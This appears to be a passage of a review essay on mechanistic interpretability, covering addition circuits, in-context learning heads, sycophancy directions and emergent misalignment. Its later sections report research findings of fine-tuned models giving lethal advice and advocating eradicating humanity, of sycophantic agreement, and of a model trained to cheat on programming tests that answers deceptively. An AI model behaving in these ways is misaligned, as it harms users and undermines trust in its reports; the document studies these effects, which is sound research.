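Unlike the clock, the pizza fails when the two inputs are opposite each other on the circle. The numbers 1 and 7 are opposite, and so are 2 and 8, so both pairs have their average at the centre. This circle alone therefore cannot distinguish a sum of 8 from a sum of 10. More generally, the pizza multiplies the clock's score by |cos((*A* − *B*)/2)|, where *A* and *B* are the angles of the two inputs. The right answer therefore scores 0.97 for 0 + 1 but only 0.26 for 10 + 3, whereas the clock would give it 1 in both cases.

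Zhong and colleagues used this difference to tell the algorithms apart. When they restricted a network with constant attention to one of its circles, the pizza formula accounted for about 99 per cent of the variation in its scores and the clock formula for about 75 per cent. The network got 33 per cent of sums right with one circle and 91 per cent with three, because pairs that are opposite on one circle need not be opposite on another. An otherwise similar network with ordinary attention got every sum right with three circles.

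Zhong and colleagues also varied the strength of attention gradually, and networks switched fairly sharply from the pizza algorithm to the clock algorithm. Some networks seemed to use neither. About two thirds of the one-layer networks, and around nine tenths of those with two to four layers, failed a strict test for whether they arranged numbers in circles. A few of the arrangements looked like lines or tangled curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for others to analyze. On this evidence, "adds correctly modulo 59" describes a mixed group of networks that use at least two types of mechanism.

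### A single abstract algorithm

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) claims that all these networks carry out versions of one procedure. The paper models this procedure on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which concerns identifying a number from its remainders. For example, thirteen of the numbers from 0 to 90 leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, but only one of those, 10, also leaves a remainder of 10 when divided by 13.

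This works because 91 is 7 × 13. 59 is prime, so it has no useful factors, but circles can still narrow down the possibilities approximately. Suppose each number is placed 17/59 of a turn further round a circle than the one before. Numbers that differ by 7 then land almost in the same place, because seven steps make just over two full turns. A neuron that responds to one will also respond to the other. McCracken and colleagues call such a group of neighbours on a circle an *approximate coset*.

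A second circle with a different step separates numbers that the first places close together. The table uses the three circles that Zhong and colleagues found in one of their pizza networks. It applies their formula to adding a number to itself, where the clock and the pizza give the same scores, and weights the circles equally.

| Distance from the right answer | Step of 17/59 turn | Step of 3/59 turn | Step of 44/59 turn | Total |
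|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 1 | −0.24 | 0.95 | −0.03 | 0.69 |
| 7 | 0.99 | −0.62 | 0.19 | 0.56 |
| 20 | 0.08 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 1.94 |

On each circle, some wrong answer gets a nearly perfect score, but no wrong answer scores well on all three. The wrong answer with the highest overall score is 20 places away from the right answer and scores less than two thirds as much.

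A network needs surprisingly few circles. McCracken and colleagues prove that if *m* circles have steps chosen at random, the right answer beats every other by more than a fraction δ of its own score, with probability at least ρ, provided that

*m* > [2 ln *n* − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)] / [ln(π/δ) − 1]

With a margin of one tenth and a probability of one half, four circles are enough for *n* = 59, and eight are enough for *n* = 5,900. In the trained networks, the number of circles did grow roughly with the logarithm of *n*.

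It is debatable whether this procedure is a mechanism type or only a description loose enough to fit several types. McCracken and colleagues call it a template that can be implemented in different ways, and compare it to a search procedure that programmers can write with different data structures. They accept that a clock and a pizza compute their results differently. They also prove that neurons respond to approximate cosets, but remark that any neuron with a sine-shaped response would satisfy the theorem. The term "approximate coset" therefore adds little for someone who already knows that the responses are sine-shaped.

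A network could have stored all 3,481 sums separately instead of developing sine-shaped responses. McCracken and colleagues trained networks with one to four layers and replaced their neurons with fitted sine waves. The networks kept their accuracy under a wide range of training conditions. When trained to add modulo 66, which has factors, the networks tended to use circles that match those factors exactly, as expected from the theory. A researcher can also recognise a sine-shaped neuron without knowing what it contributes to addition, so this account, unlike "whatever selects", doesn't identify components only by their role.

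The template therefore describes something the networks really share, but leaves out whether they combine the two inputs by multiplying or averaging. It can explain why a few circles are enough for both the clock and pizza algorithms, but not why one network is less certain about inputs that are far apart, because that depends on how the network combines them. Counting the two algorithms as one type is partly a matter of convention, as Craver argued about mechanisms in general.

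### Whether the clock exists

Much the same team then questioned whether there had been two algorithms to unify. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, studied neurons whose input has the form

cos(*A* + φ) + cos(*B* + ψ)

where φ and ψ are shifts that the network learns. If the two shifts are equal in every neuron, the neurons together carry only the sum of the two points on the circle, as in the pizza. If the shifts are unrelated, the neurons carry both points separately, and the possible combinations form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. In neither case do the neurons carry the clock's combined angle.

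Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found the pizza algorithm's disc in a model that Zhong and colleagues had released as an example of the clock algorithm. Two dimensions captured more than 99 per cent of the variation in the group of neurons they plotted. Across hundreds of newly trained networks, those with ordinary attention and those with constant attention had almost the same pattern of shifts. The researchers conclude that the clock is possible in theory but does not arise in practice.

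The differences that Zhong and colleagues measured remain despite this result. On a scale where 1 means that the distance between the inputs has no effect on the right answer's score, the supposed clock network was at 0.85 and the pizza network at 0.17. The two networks may share a representation at one stage but use it differently afterwards.

Networks that receive the two numbers side by side form a torus. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues place the torus and the disc in one family, since adding the two points turns the torus into the disc. However, this addition makes opposite pairs indistinguishable, so the family includes both networks that can tell these pairs apart and networks that can't.

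The shared geometry may also have an explanation without circuits. *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks* (2026) argues that if a network learns that the order and grouping of additions make no difference, its representations of numbers must form a closed loop that winds around several circles at once. Like the explanation of universality in physics, this argument derives a common pattern from a few general features, whatever the components are. But the derivation begins by placing the numbers on a continuous loop, so it assumes part of the shape it is meant to explain.

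### How language models add

The networks above learned only modular addition. Language models learn ordinary addition from text, along with everything else, and their circuits are harder to isolate. Nikankin and colleagues studied four language models: Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. In Llama3-8B, a few attention heads bring the numbers and the operator to the final position, where MLPs in the middle and later layers produce the answer. This circuit had a faithfulness of 0.96. Within those MLPs, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 per cent, were enough for the model to answer correctly.

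Most of these neurons respond to simple patterns. One responds to subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Some others respond when a number is even. Nikankin and colleagues classified 91 per cent of the important neurons as following rules of this kind, and called the model's method a "bag of heuristics". The rules can identify an answer in combination. If one neuron raises the scores of numbers from 90 to 99 and another raises the scores of numbers ending in 5, only 95 has its score raised by both.

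To test whether the rules matter, the researchers switched off all the neurons that followed a particular rule. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95 per cent, on problems where the rule applied, and fell less on other problems. Switching off neurons from several relevant rules at once did more damage. The problems that the model got wrong had slightly more relevant neurons than those it got right, so a shortage of rules does not explain the errors. On the problems it got wrong, the relevant neurons gave the right answer less total support.

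Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They gave GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and the models got 80.5, 77.2 and 98.0 per cent right, respectively. In each model, the internal representation of a number *a* was close to a mixture of nine quantities: *a* itself, and the sine and cosine of 360° × *a*/*T* for *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this shape a helix because it combines movement along a line with movement around circles. For example, 36 and 46 are at the same point on the circle for *T* = 10, which tracks the last digit, but at different points along the line.

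They tested the helix in GPT-J by patching, which meant replacing the representation of a wrong number with that of the right one and measuring how far the right answer's score rose. The full representation raised the score by 8.34, a nine-part helix fitted to the representation by 7.21, and a general statistical summary of the same size by 6.13. The helix did worse than the summary on multiplication, division and a simple equation, so these models probably don't represent numbers with a helix alone.

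Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add using a version of the clock algorithm. In GPT-J, attention heads carry the helices for the two numbers to the final position, MLPs in layers 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for the sum, and later layers read off the answer. They have good evidence that a helix for the sum appears, but this is weaker evidence for the clock, because the clock and pizza algorithms both start with numbers on circles and end with the angle of their sum, and differ in the step between.

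A third study, Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a larger commercial model, adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimates the size of the answer, while another works out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 must end in 5. Together they give 95 as long as the estimate is off by less than 5. An estimate of 92, for example, is closer to 95 than to any other number ending in 5. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of carrying the 1.

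### Do these findings conflict?

The three accounts are partly about different things. Kantamneni and Tegmark describe how a model represents numbers, Nikankin and colleagues describe what single neurons respond to, and Anthropic's researchers describe the routes by which information reaches the answer. One neuron can fit all three descriptions. For example, a neuron whose input follows the circle for *T* = 10 and peaks at sums ending in 5 uses the helix, applies a rule about last digits, and is part of the last-digit pathway. The first two studies both examined GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so differences between models cannot account for the disagreement.

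Researchers still disagree about how systematic the computation is. If a model rotates a helix, the same operation should work for every pair of numbers, but if it relies on many separately learned rules, the computation may depend on which rules cover a given problem. Errors don't show that a model uses separate rules, because an imprecise rotation would also produce some. A better test would be to turn the last-digit circle by one step inside the model and see whether the last digit of the answer changes by one for all pairs of numbers or only for some.

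In all these networks, including those trained on modular addition, each component supports a set of answers and the right answer gets the most support. That description would also fit a network that identifies birds from their size and colour. An explanation of how a network adds has to specify which sets the components pick out and how they detect them, and the networks differ in both. The modular networks use a handful of circles that depend on training. The language models tend to use circles that suit decimal numbers, and they also represent a number's size, which modular addition does not require.

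All three studies also used models that read a short number as a single unit. Nikankin and colleagues warn that a model reading one digit at a time might add differently, since the methods people learn depend on separating the digits. Even a mechanism shared by all these models would therefore not explain addition by language models in general. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) still describes a unified understanding of how such models do arithmetic as an open problem.

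It is also unclear whether different operations share a mechanism. Nikankin and colleagues found that about 45 per cent of the important neurons for each of the four basic operations were unique to that operation. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) compares circuits both by the parts they share and by *cross-task faithfulness*, which measures how well the circuit for one task performs another. Two circuits with few neurons in common might still perform each other's tasks well.

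### Several explanations for one network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Maxime Méloux and colleagues asked whether the usual tests pick out one explanation even for a single network. They trained networks on simple logical functions, keeping the networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. They found that several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, that one circuit could have several interpretations, and that several algorithms could match the same network under intervention.

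A hand-made example shows how this can happen. The function "exclusive or" gives 1 if exactly one of two inputs, *a* and *b*, is 1, and is the same as addition modulo 2. Suppose one neuron computes *u* = *a* + *b*, another computes *v*, which is 1 if both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise, and the network answers "yes" if *u* − 2*v* is above one half. On one interpretation, the network does logic. It uses *u* to detect whether at least one input is on and *v* to detect whether both are, and answers "yes" if at least one is on but not both. On the other interpretation, it does arithmetic. It uses *u* to count the inputs that are on, and uses *v* to subtract 2 when the count reaches 2.

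The two interpretations differ on whether *u* = 1 and *u* = 2 mean the same thing. Yet if a researcher replaces *u* or *v* with its value from any other input, both predict the same yes or no answer. Tests that only make such replacements and record only the final answer therefore cannot distinguish logic from arithmetic.

Méloux and colleagues consider the reply that an explanation may not have to be unique. If two accounts both predict what a network will do and how to change it, an engineer can use either. But this does not help someone who wants to know whether two networks share a mechanism. A researcher could describe one network as doing logic and an identical one as doing arithmetic, and wrongly conclude that they compute exclusive or (XOR) by different mechanisms. In the dispute over the clock, two teams did classify the same trained network differently.

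The other reply is to hold explanations to a stricter standard. In the example, a researcher could set *v* to 0 when both inputs are on and look at the number the network computes before it answers. The number is 2, as the arithmetical interpretation predicts. If the network were only representing "true", the number would be the same as when one input is on. Closer inspection won't resolve every ambiguity, however. If a network contains two complete circuits for the same task, both explanations are correct.

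It is unclear how far the problem extends to language models, where nobody can check every candidate explanation. More components allow more possible explanations, but the explanation of a component that contributes to many tasks has to fit all of them, which may rule some out.

### Mechanisms in parallel

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) argue that language models use a hierarchy of mechanisms, so we should not expect to find only one type. The hierarchy runs from memorised fragments of text and rules based on shallow correlations at the bottom to compact circuits that capture a general principle at the top. A model that learns a higher mechanism may keep the lower ones. They therefore recommend asking which mechanisms a given model uses for a given task, and how high in the hierarchy those mechanisms are.

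Parallel mechanisms make a phenomenon heterogeneous in a different way from dizziness, since both pathways in Claude 3.5 Haiku contribute to the same answer. They could also be called two parts of one mechanism. A useful test is whether each pathway could produce the answer without the other. Neither the estimate nor the last digit is enough alone, so the two are better described as parts. A memorised answer and a working method of calculation would be better described as two mechanisms, because either would be enough.

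Switching off one of the rules that Nikankin and colleagues found lowers a model's accuracy without destroying it, so the rules partly compensate for one another. The model also uses different rules for different problems. The neurons that help it compute 226 − 68 may differ from those that help with 700 − 3, even though it combines rules in a similar way to produce both answers.

Beckmann and Queloz point out that the coexistence of higher and lower mechanisms affects how reliable these models are as sources of knowledge. A model that correctly answers 2 + 2 may have memorised the answer, and if so, its success is no evidence that it can add 36 and 59.

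## Broad behaviours of language models: learning from examples, sycophancy and emergent misalignment

Many behaviours of language models are harder to define than addition. A model can pick up a task from a few examples (in-context learning), agree with a user who is wrong (sycophancy), or start giving malicious advice after training on faulty code (emergent misalignment). Researchers have looked for a mechanism behind each behaviour.

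### Induction heads and function vectors

A language model can get better at a task by using examples or other information in the prompt, without any change to its weights. This is called *in-context learning*. For example, given "hot → cold, big → small, tall →", a model will usually continue with "short".

An early explanation relied on *induction heads*, which are attention heads that continue repeated sequences. Models read text in short units, which we can treat as words. Suppose the prompt is "lamp river stone lamp":

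1. A head in an early layer copies information about each word to the next position. The position of "river" now carries the information that "lamp" came just before it.
2. At the second "lamp", an induction head in a later layer compares the current word with this information at every earlier position.
3. The match is at "river", so the head gives that position most of its attention.
4. The head copies "river" forward, which raises its score as the next word.

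Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) argued in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that induction heads drive in-context learning. They measured how much better a model predicts the 500th word of a text than the 50th. In small models, this gap grew when induction heads appeared during training, and it shrank when the researchers disabled those heads. Disabling most other heads seemed to widen the gap, possibly because the damage made ordinary prediction worse and so left more words for the context to help with.

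Simple induction cannot explain the example with opposites. At the last arrow, an induction head would match the earlier arrows and copy "cold" or "small". In 2023, research groups led by Eric Todd and Roee Hendel found that some heads instead carry a compact summary of the task, which Todd's group called a *function vector*. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, describe how to find one:

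1. Give the model many prompts that each contain ten correct examples of a task, and record each head's average output.
2. Shuffle the answers, so that "hot" might go with "small". The examples no longer reveal the task.
3. Replace one head's output with its average from the correct prompts, and measure how much the probability of the right answer rises. The heads that raise it most are *function vector heads*.
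4. Add up the average outputs of these heads. The total is the function vector for that task.

In most of the models that Yin and Steinhardt tested, adding this vector while the model processed a shuffled prompt restored most of the lost accuracy. Researchers can tell from the vector which task the model will perform, but not how it will perform it. For example, when the model is given a function vector for opposites, some later part of the network still has to produce "short" from "tall".

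### Which heads matter

Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads with function vector heads in 12 models with between 70 million and 7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers such as weights). In seven models, the top 2 per cent of heads of each kind had none in common, and in the other five the overlap was 5 to 15 per cent. However, function vector heads typically scored higher on induction than at least 90 per cent of all heads, so disabling the best induction heads could also disable some function vector heads.

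To separate the effects of the two kinds of head, researchers disabled induction heads while sparing the top function vector heads, and then did the reverse. In models with more than a billion parameters, disabling the function vector heads substantially reduced accuracy on tasks learned from examples, while disabling the induction heads reduced it no more than disabling random heads did. In the smallest model, the two kinds mattered about equally.

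The two teams had been explaining different things under the same name. Olsson and colleagues had measured the gap between the 50th and 500th words, and in models with more than 345 million parameters, this gap depended more on induction heads, though less so as models got larger.

Yin and Steinhardt's comparison may favour function vector heads, because researchers identify those heads by their effect on learning from examples, but identify induction heads by how they attend to repeated strings of random words. Yin and Steinhardt reduced this problem by choosing heads on one set of tasks and testing them on others, which showed that the same heads help with many tasks. Still, "function vector head" comes closer than "induction head" to describing only a role, since researchers can recognise a function vector head only by testing whether it helps.

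The mechanism may also change during training. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps and function vector heads after about 16,000, but accuracy began to rise when the induction heads appeared. Many function vector heads started out as induction heads, and no heads changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that learning induction first helps a model develop the more complex mechanism, though this doesn't explain the function vector heads that never performed induction. They also consider whether function vector heads combine induction with something else, but then disabling the ones with low induction scores should have done less harm than it did. Whichever explanation is right, a model that could already learn from examples at step 5,000 probably did so differently from the finished model.

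### A wider meaning of in-context learning

Andrew Lampinen and colleagues argued in 2024 that learning from a few examples is one part of a broad spectrum of in-context learning. In their view, a model learns in context whenever earlier text helps it predict later text, which includes following instructions, playing a role, continuing a series of numbers and working out what a pronoun refers to. Induction heads and function vectors would then be two mechanisms among many, and it would be surprising if one circuit produced the whole spectrum.

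The spectrum could still have a different type of unified explanation. *Explanation in an Emerging Science of Large Language Models*, an ICML 2026 paper, maps research on in-context learning along four axes: the level of organisation an explanation describes, its mode of analysis, the span of time it covers and how widely it generalises. An account of attention heads in a finished model need not compete with an account of how training produces them, because the two cover different spans of time. Training rewards a model for predicting text, and earlier text usually helps with that. This may explain why models acquire all the abilities on Lampinen's spectrum, but it doesn't explain how any of them work in a finished model.

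### Agreement and praise

*Sycophancy* is undue agreement with the user or undue praise. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) tested whether the two have the same internal basis. A user might write, "I believe 18 − 12 = 5. What do you think?" Answering 5 is sycophantic agreement, and "You are brilliant" is sycophantic praise. The researchers compared both with genuine agreement, in which the user's claim is true. In their main experiments, they used only questions that the model answered correctly when the user gave no opinion, to avoid mistaking ignorance for sycophancy.

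They looked for a *direction* for each behaviour, a line in the space of the model's internal activity along which the behaviour appears to be encoded. To find it, they took the model's average activity when the behaviour was present and subtracted its average activity when the behaviour was absent. Suppose a model had only two neurons, with average activity of (3, 1) when it praised the user and (1, 1) when it didn't. The direction for praise would be (2, 0). Researchers compare directions by their *cosine similarity*, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

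In Qwen3-30B, an open model from Alibaba, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were almost identical in the early layers, with a similarity of about 0.99. The similarity fell to about 0.07 by layer 25, then rose somewhat near the end. The direction for praise had a similarity below 0.2 to both kinds of agreement throughout. The same pattern appeared in four other models.

The model might encode whether a claim is true without using that information to decide whether to agree. To test this, Vennemeyer and colleagues *steered* the models by adding a multiple of a direction to the internal activity and seeing how the answers changed. The table gives the average change in the targeted behaviour, in percentage points, and then, in brackets, the average of the largest change in either of the other two behaviours.

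| Model | Sycophantic agreement | Genuine agreement | Praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 16.6 (1.0) | 8.7 (0.4) | 9.3 (0.4) |
| Qwen3-4B | 10.4 (1.5) | 4.1 (0.2) | 3.9 (0.0) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.1 (0.6) | 7.6 (2.2) | 38.8 (7.9) |

The separation was less clear in more realistic conversations. In one test, a user pressed a false assumption over several turns. Steering Qwen3-30B towards sycophantic agreement made it give in earlier and change its position more often. Compared with steering along the direction for genuine agreement, the effect on timing was 13 times as large, but the effect on the number of changes was only 1.4 times as large.

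Other researchers had already reduced "sycophancy" with a single direction. Vennemeyer and colleagues explain that this doesn't imply a single mechanism, because a direction can work by combining several things. In the two-neuron example, suppose the direction for sycophantic agreement is (0, 2). A researcher who mixes equal numbers of praise and agreement examples gets an average direction of (1, 1), and adding it increases both behaviours.

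### A split that depends on the model

Sycophantic agreement may have more than one form. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, separated cases in which a model accepts a false claim from cases in which it gives up a neutral position to endorse the user's opinion. For each form, they trained a *probe*, a simple classifier, to detect the behaviour from the model's internal activity, and tested it on the other form. A probe that scores 0.5 is at chance, and one that scores 1 is perfect.

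| Probe | Tested on | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | Factual | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Factual | Opinion | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Opinion | Opinion | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Opinion | Factual | 0.87 | 0.70 |

The two forms have nearly the same direction in Google's Gemma, with a similarity of 0.84, but not in Meta's Llama, where the similarity is −0.11. Steering with the direction for one form also worked well on the other in Gemma, but much less well in Llama. Baez and colleagues caution that the two sets of conversations may differ in ways unrelated to sycophancy.

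These results don't contradict those of Vennemeyer and colleagues, who separated agreement from praise and did not compare facts with opinions. They do suggest that whether agreeing with false facts is the same as agreeing with opinions depends on the model. A developer who finds a single direction for both in Gemma has little reason to expect one in Llama. In Llama, Baez and colleagues could reduce opinion sycophancy to 14 per cent with one combined direction before the answers deteriorated too much, and to 7 per cent by adjusting the two directions separately.

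### Bad code and bad advice

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on programming requests answered with insecure code. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a small set of examples. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that it told users to electrocute themselves and advocated eradicating humanity. Such broad misbehaviour after training on a narrow task is called *emergent misalignment*. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) notes that the effect did not arise when the training code was secure, or when it was insecure but presented as educational. The code's apparent purpose therefore seems to matter as well as its flaws.

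Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, a study from OpenAI, produced the same effect with bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and five other subjects. To find out what had changed inside GPT-4o, they used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that describes a model's activity as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each feature has its own direction. They proceeded as follows:

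1. Measure the average activity of 2.1 million features on a set of test questions, before and after the harmful training.
2. Select the 1,000 features whose activity rose most.
3. Steer the original model with each of them, and keep the ten that cause the most misalignment while the answers remain coherent.
4. Steer the misaligned models in the opposite direction and check whether they improve.

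The most powerful feature was most active on toxic speech by morally dubious characters, so Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it made the misaligned models behave better. It was more active in every misaligned model they examined than in any aligned one.

Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns to imitate many characters, some of them malicious, when it first learns to predict text. Training on bad car advice strengthens a malicious character, because that is one way to make such advice more likely. The character's other habits then show up in answers about other subjects. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) provide some support for this account in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. They searched a million web documents for text related to the features that control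 misalignment in four open models, and found recurring stories about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that the relevant directions can be extracted from a model before any harmful fine-tuning.

In 2025, Anna Soligo and colleagues also found a common direction by subtracting average activity on aligned answers from average activity on misaligned ones. Wang and colleagues report that removing this direction improved many models that had been trained differently. Directions from different training sets mostly had similarities above 0.8. On this evidence, emergent misalignment looked much more unified than sycophancy.

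### Different kinds of misbehaviour

Wang and colleagues' own results were already too complicated for a single persona to explain, as no one feature produced quite the same misbehaviour as any of the fine-tuned models. Steering GPT-4o with the toxic persona feature made it recommend more illegal acts but did not make it less accurate, whereas steering with a feature for sarcasm and satire did. Obviously wrong advice tended to activate sarcasm features, while subtly wrong advice activated a feature for understatement. Models trained on insecure code were more likely to mention a desire for control, and those trained on bad advice were more likely to give users harmful advice.

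Researchers usually report the share of answers that another language model judges misaligned, which conceals such differences. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on 13 data sets and measured eight behaviours separately, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy. If the rate of a behaviour rises from *r* to *r′*, they score the change as

(*r′* − *r*) / (1 − *r*)

so that a rise from 60 to 80 per cent scores 0.5, half of the possible increase. They then compared pairs of fine-tuned models with identical overall rates on the eight questions that Betley and colleagues had made standard. In 68 per cent of these pairs, the models' scores differed by more than 0.2 on at least one behaviour. The training set of insecure code had an average rate of zero on the standard questions, although it raised the score for discrimination by 0.18.

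The standard rate still correlated at 0.84 with the average change in the eight behaviours across all 104 combinations of model and data set. This would make sense if harmful training had a common effect that varied in strength, along with other effects specific to each model and data set. But correlated behaviours don't establish a common cause, and the models that judged the answers can make mistakes.

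### When the direction fails to transfer

The training sets behind the most similar directions all consisted of advice. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, tested whether this format mattered by rewriting the same content as code. For example, they turned false medical advice about donating blood into a programming task about who is eligible to donate. The code versions produced about half as much misalignment as the advice versions on average across several data sets, and the two formats also produced different directions.

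| Model | Training sets compared | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Bad medical advice and risky financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Bad medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Bad medical advice and unpopular tastes in art and music | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Bad medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Bad medical advice and unpopular tastes as code | −0.12 |

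Two directions can share a component and still have a low cosine similarity. Suppose the directions from two training sets are (1, 3, 0) and (1, 0, 3), where the first number measures a malicious persona and the other two measure features of each data set's format. Their similarity is 0.1, although both contain the same amount of the persona. The directions (3, 1, 0) and (3, 0, 1) have a similarity of 0.9, although each contains a format feature that the other lacks.

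Li and colleagues have stronger evidence from an intervention. They took the direction from a version of Olmo trained on insecure code and removed it from a version trained on bad medical advice. This significantly increased misalignment, whereas removing the medical model's own direction reduced it. If format merely diluted a persona that both models shared, that would not explain the increase.

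They conclude that no general misalignment direction transfers across all such models. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) studies a related effect, in which aligned training data makes a model misbehave, and similarly finds that the directions are specific to each domain, with no single vector for "evilness". Wang and colleagues did find the toxic persona feature in GPT-4o trained on either code or advice, but they studied a different model and identified features by a different method, so the disagreement might come from either difference or both.

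### From a shared direction to a shared mechanism

Misaligned models might not share a mechanism even if they all had the same direction. A direction describes a state of the network, while a mechanism also includes the parts that produce that state and the parts that turn it into an answer. A shared direction could be a stage that different causes reach by different routes, as the death of retinal cells is in retinitis pigmentosa.

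Steering a model along a direction also doesn't show whether the model normally uses that direction. Similarly, an experimenter can make a nerve terminal release transmitter without an impulse, even though an impulse usually triggers the release. Removing the direction is a better test, because the behaviour should weaken if the model relies on it.

It can also be unclear what a direction encodes. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, discuss a probe that seemed to detect whether a model represented a statement as true. Its makers had trained it on affirmative statements, and it failed on statements containing "not". Later researchers concluded that one direction tracks truth in general while another depends on whether the statement is affirmative or negative. A direction for misalignment could similarly encode something that merely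 accompanies misaligned answers in the researchers' examples, such as a blunt style.

Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for the components that produce the direction. They fine-tuned three copies of a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, one each on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. They then transferred the output of one attention head at a time from each fine-tuned copy to the original model, and measured how far this moved the original's activity towards misalignment. Out of 368 heads, three ranked in the top five for every copy. If the rankings were random, the chance of even one head appearing in all three top fives would be about one in a thousand.

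To test whether these heads affect behaviour, Haseeb and Tahir replaced the output of the top five heads in each copy with what the original model would have produced. The last column gives the average for ten random sets of heads from the same layers.

| Training | Misaligned answers | After replacing the top five heads | After replacing random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
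| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

They also exchanged the outputs of the three shared heads between copies. Together, the outputs from another copy restored on average between 59 and 119 per cent of the effect that a copy's own heads had on its preference for harmful answers. The heads therefore seem to function similarly as a group in each copy, which is better evidence of a common mechanism than similar directions alone.

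However, the evidence covers a narrow range of cases. The behavioural tests used only nine prompts, and more than half of the medical copy's misalignment remained after the replacement, so other parts of the model must contribute. All three training sets consisted of advice, the format in which Li and colleagues also found similar directions. Researchers can match the copies' heads by position because the copies began with the same weights. For models with different architectures, they would have to compare what the heads do.

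### Detecting and correcting misalignment in new cases

A feature can be a useful warning sign of a behaviour it doesn't cause. When Wang and colleagues mixed bad examples into good training data, 5 per cent was enough to make the toxic persona feature more active, though their tests found no misalignment at that level. The feature also became more active in a version of GPT-4o trained to cheat on programming tests. That model showed no misalignment on the main evaluation, but it more often gave confident answers to questions that required tools it could not use. Steering with the toxic persona feature did not increase this deception, but steering with a deception feature did. A developer monitoring the toxic persona feature could therefore detect a problem that suppressing the feature would not fix.

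Correcting a model with a direction taken from elsewhere is riskier, since Li and colleagues made misalignment worse that way. A developer would need to test the correction on each new kind of training data. Retraining on good examples may be safer because it doesn't require finding the right direction. Wang and colleagues almost eliminated misalignment in a model trained on insecure code by retraining it on about 120 examples of secure code, and correct health advice worked nearly as well. But on a broader set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour did not fully return to their original levels. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also reports almost immediate recovery at first, but attributes this largely to differences in the length of the training answers. Once the lengths matched, models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

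Li and colleagues measured how far each test question was from the harmful training data in the original model's internal representations. The closer the question was, the more malicious the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and malice. Developers can calculate these distances before fine-tuning, which could help them decide where to look for malicious answers. However, Li and colleagues chose the layer that gave the best correlation in each case, so the method may work less well on a new model.

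*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) finds that misalignment spreads more easily to new subjects than to new tasks. A model that learned to misbehave as a tutor was likely to misbehave when tutoring in other subjects. A model trained to give misaligned critiques was much less likely to misbehave as a tutor. Testing a suspect model on more subjects could therefore miss misbehaviour that appears only on other tasks.

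## Whether a whole language model can have a unified explanation

Researchers usually look for the mechanism behind one behaviour at a time, such as in-context learning or sycophancy. An explanation of a whole language model would have to cover far more, and it could be unified in several ways:

- **Unity within a model.** One type of mechanism produces all of a model's behaviours.
- **Unity across models.** One type of mechanism produces the same behaviour, such as addition, in different models.
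- **Unity of origin.** One account of training explains why models develop the mechanisms they have, however varied those are.

These kinds of unity are largely independent. Unity of origin is etiological, since it concerns how mechanisms came about, while the other two are constitutive, since they concern how mechanisms work. Lungs and gills both arose by natural selection, but a physiologist still has to explain separately how each works. Similarly, a good theory of training could leave researchers with thousands of different circuits to describe.

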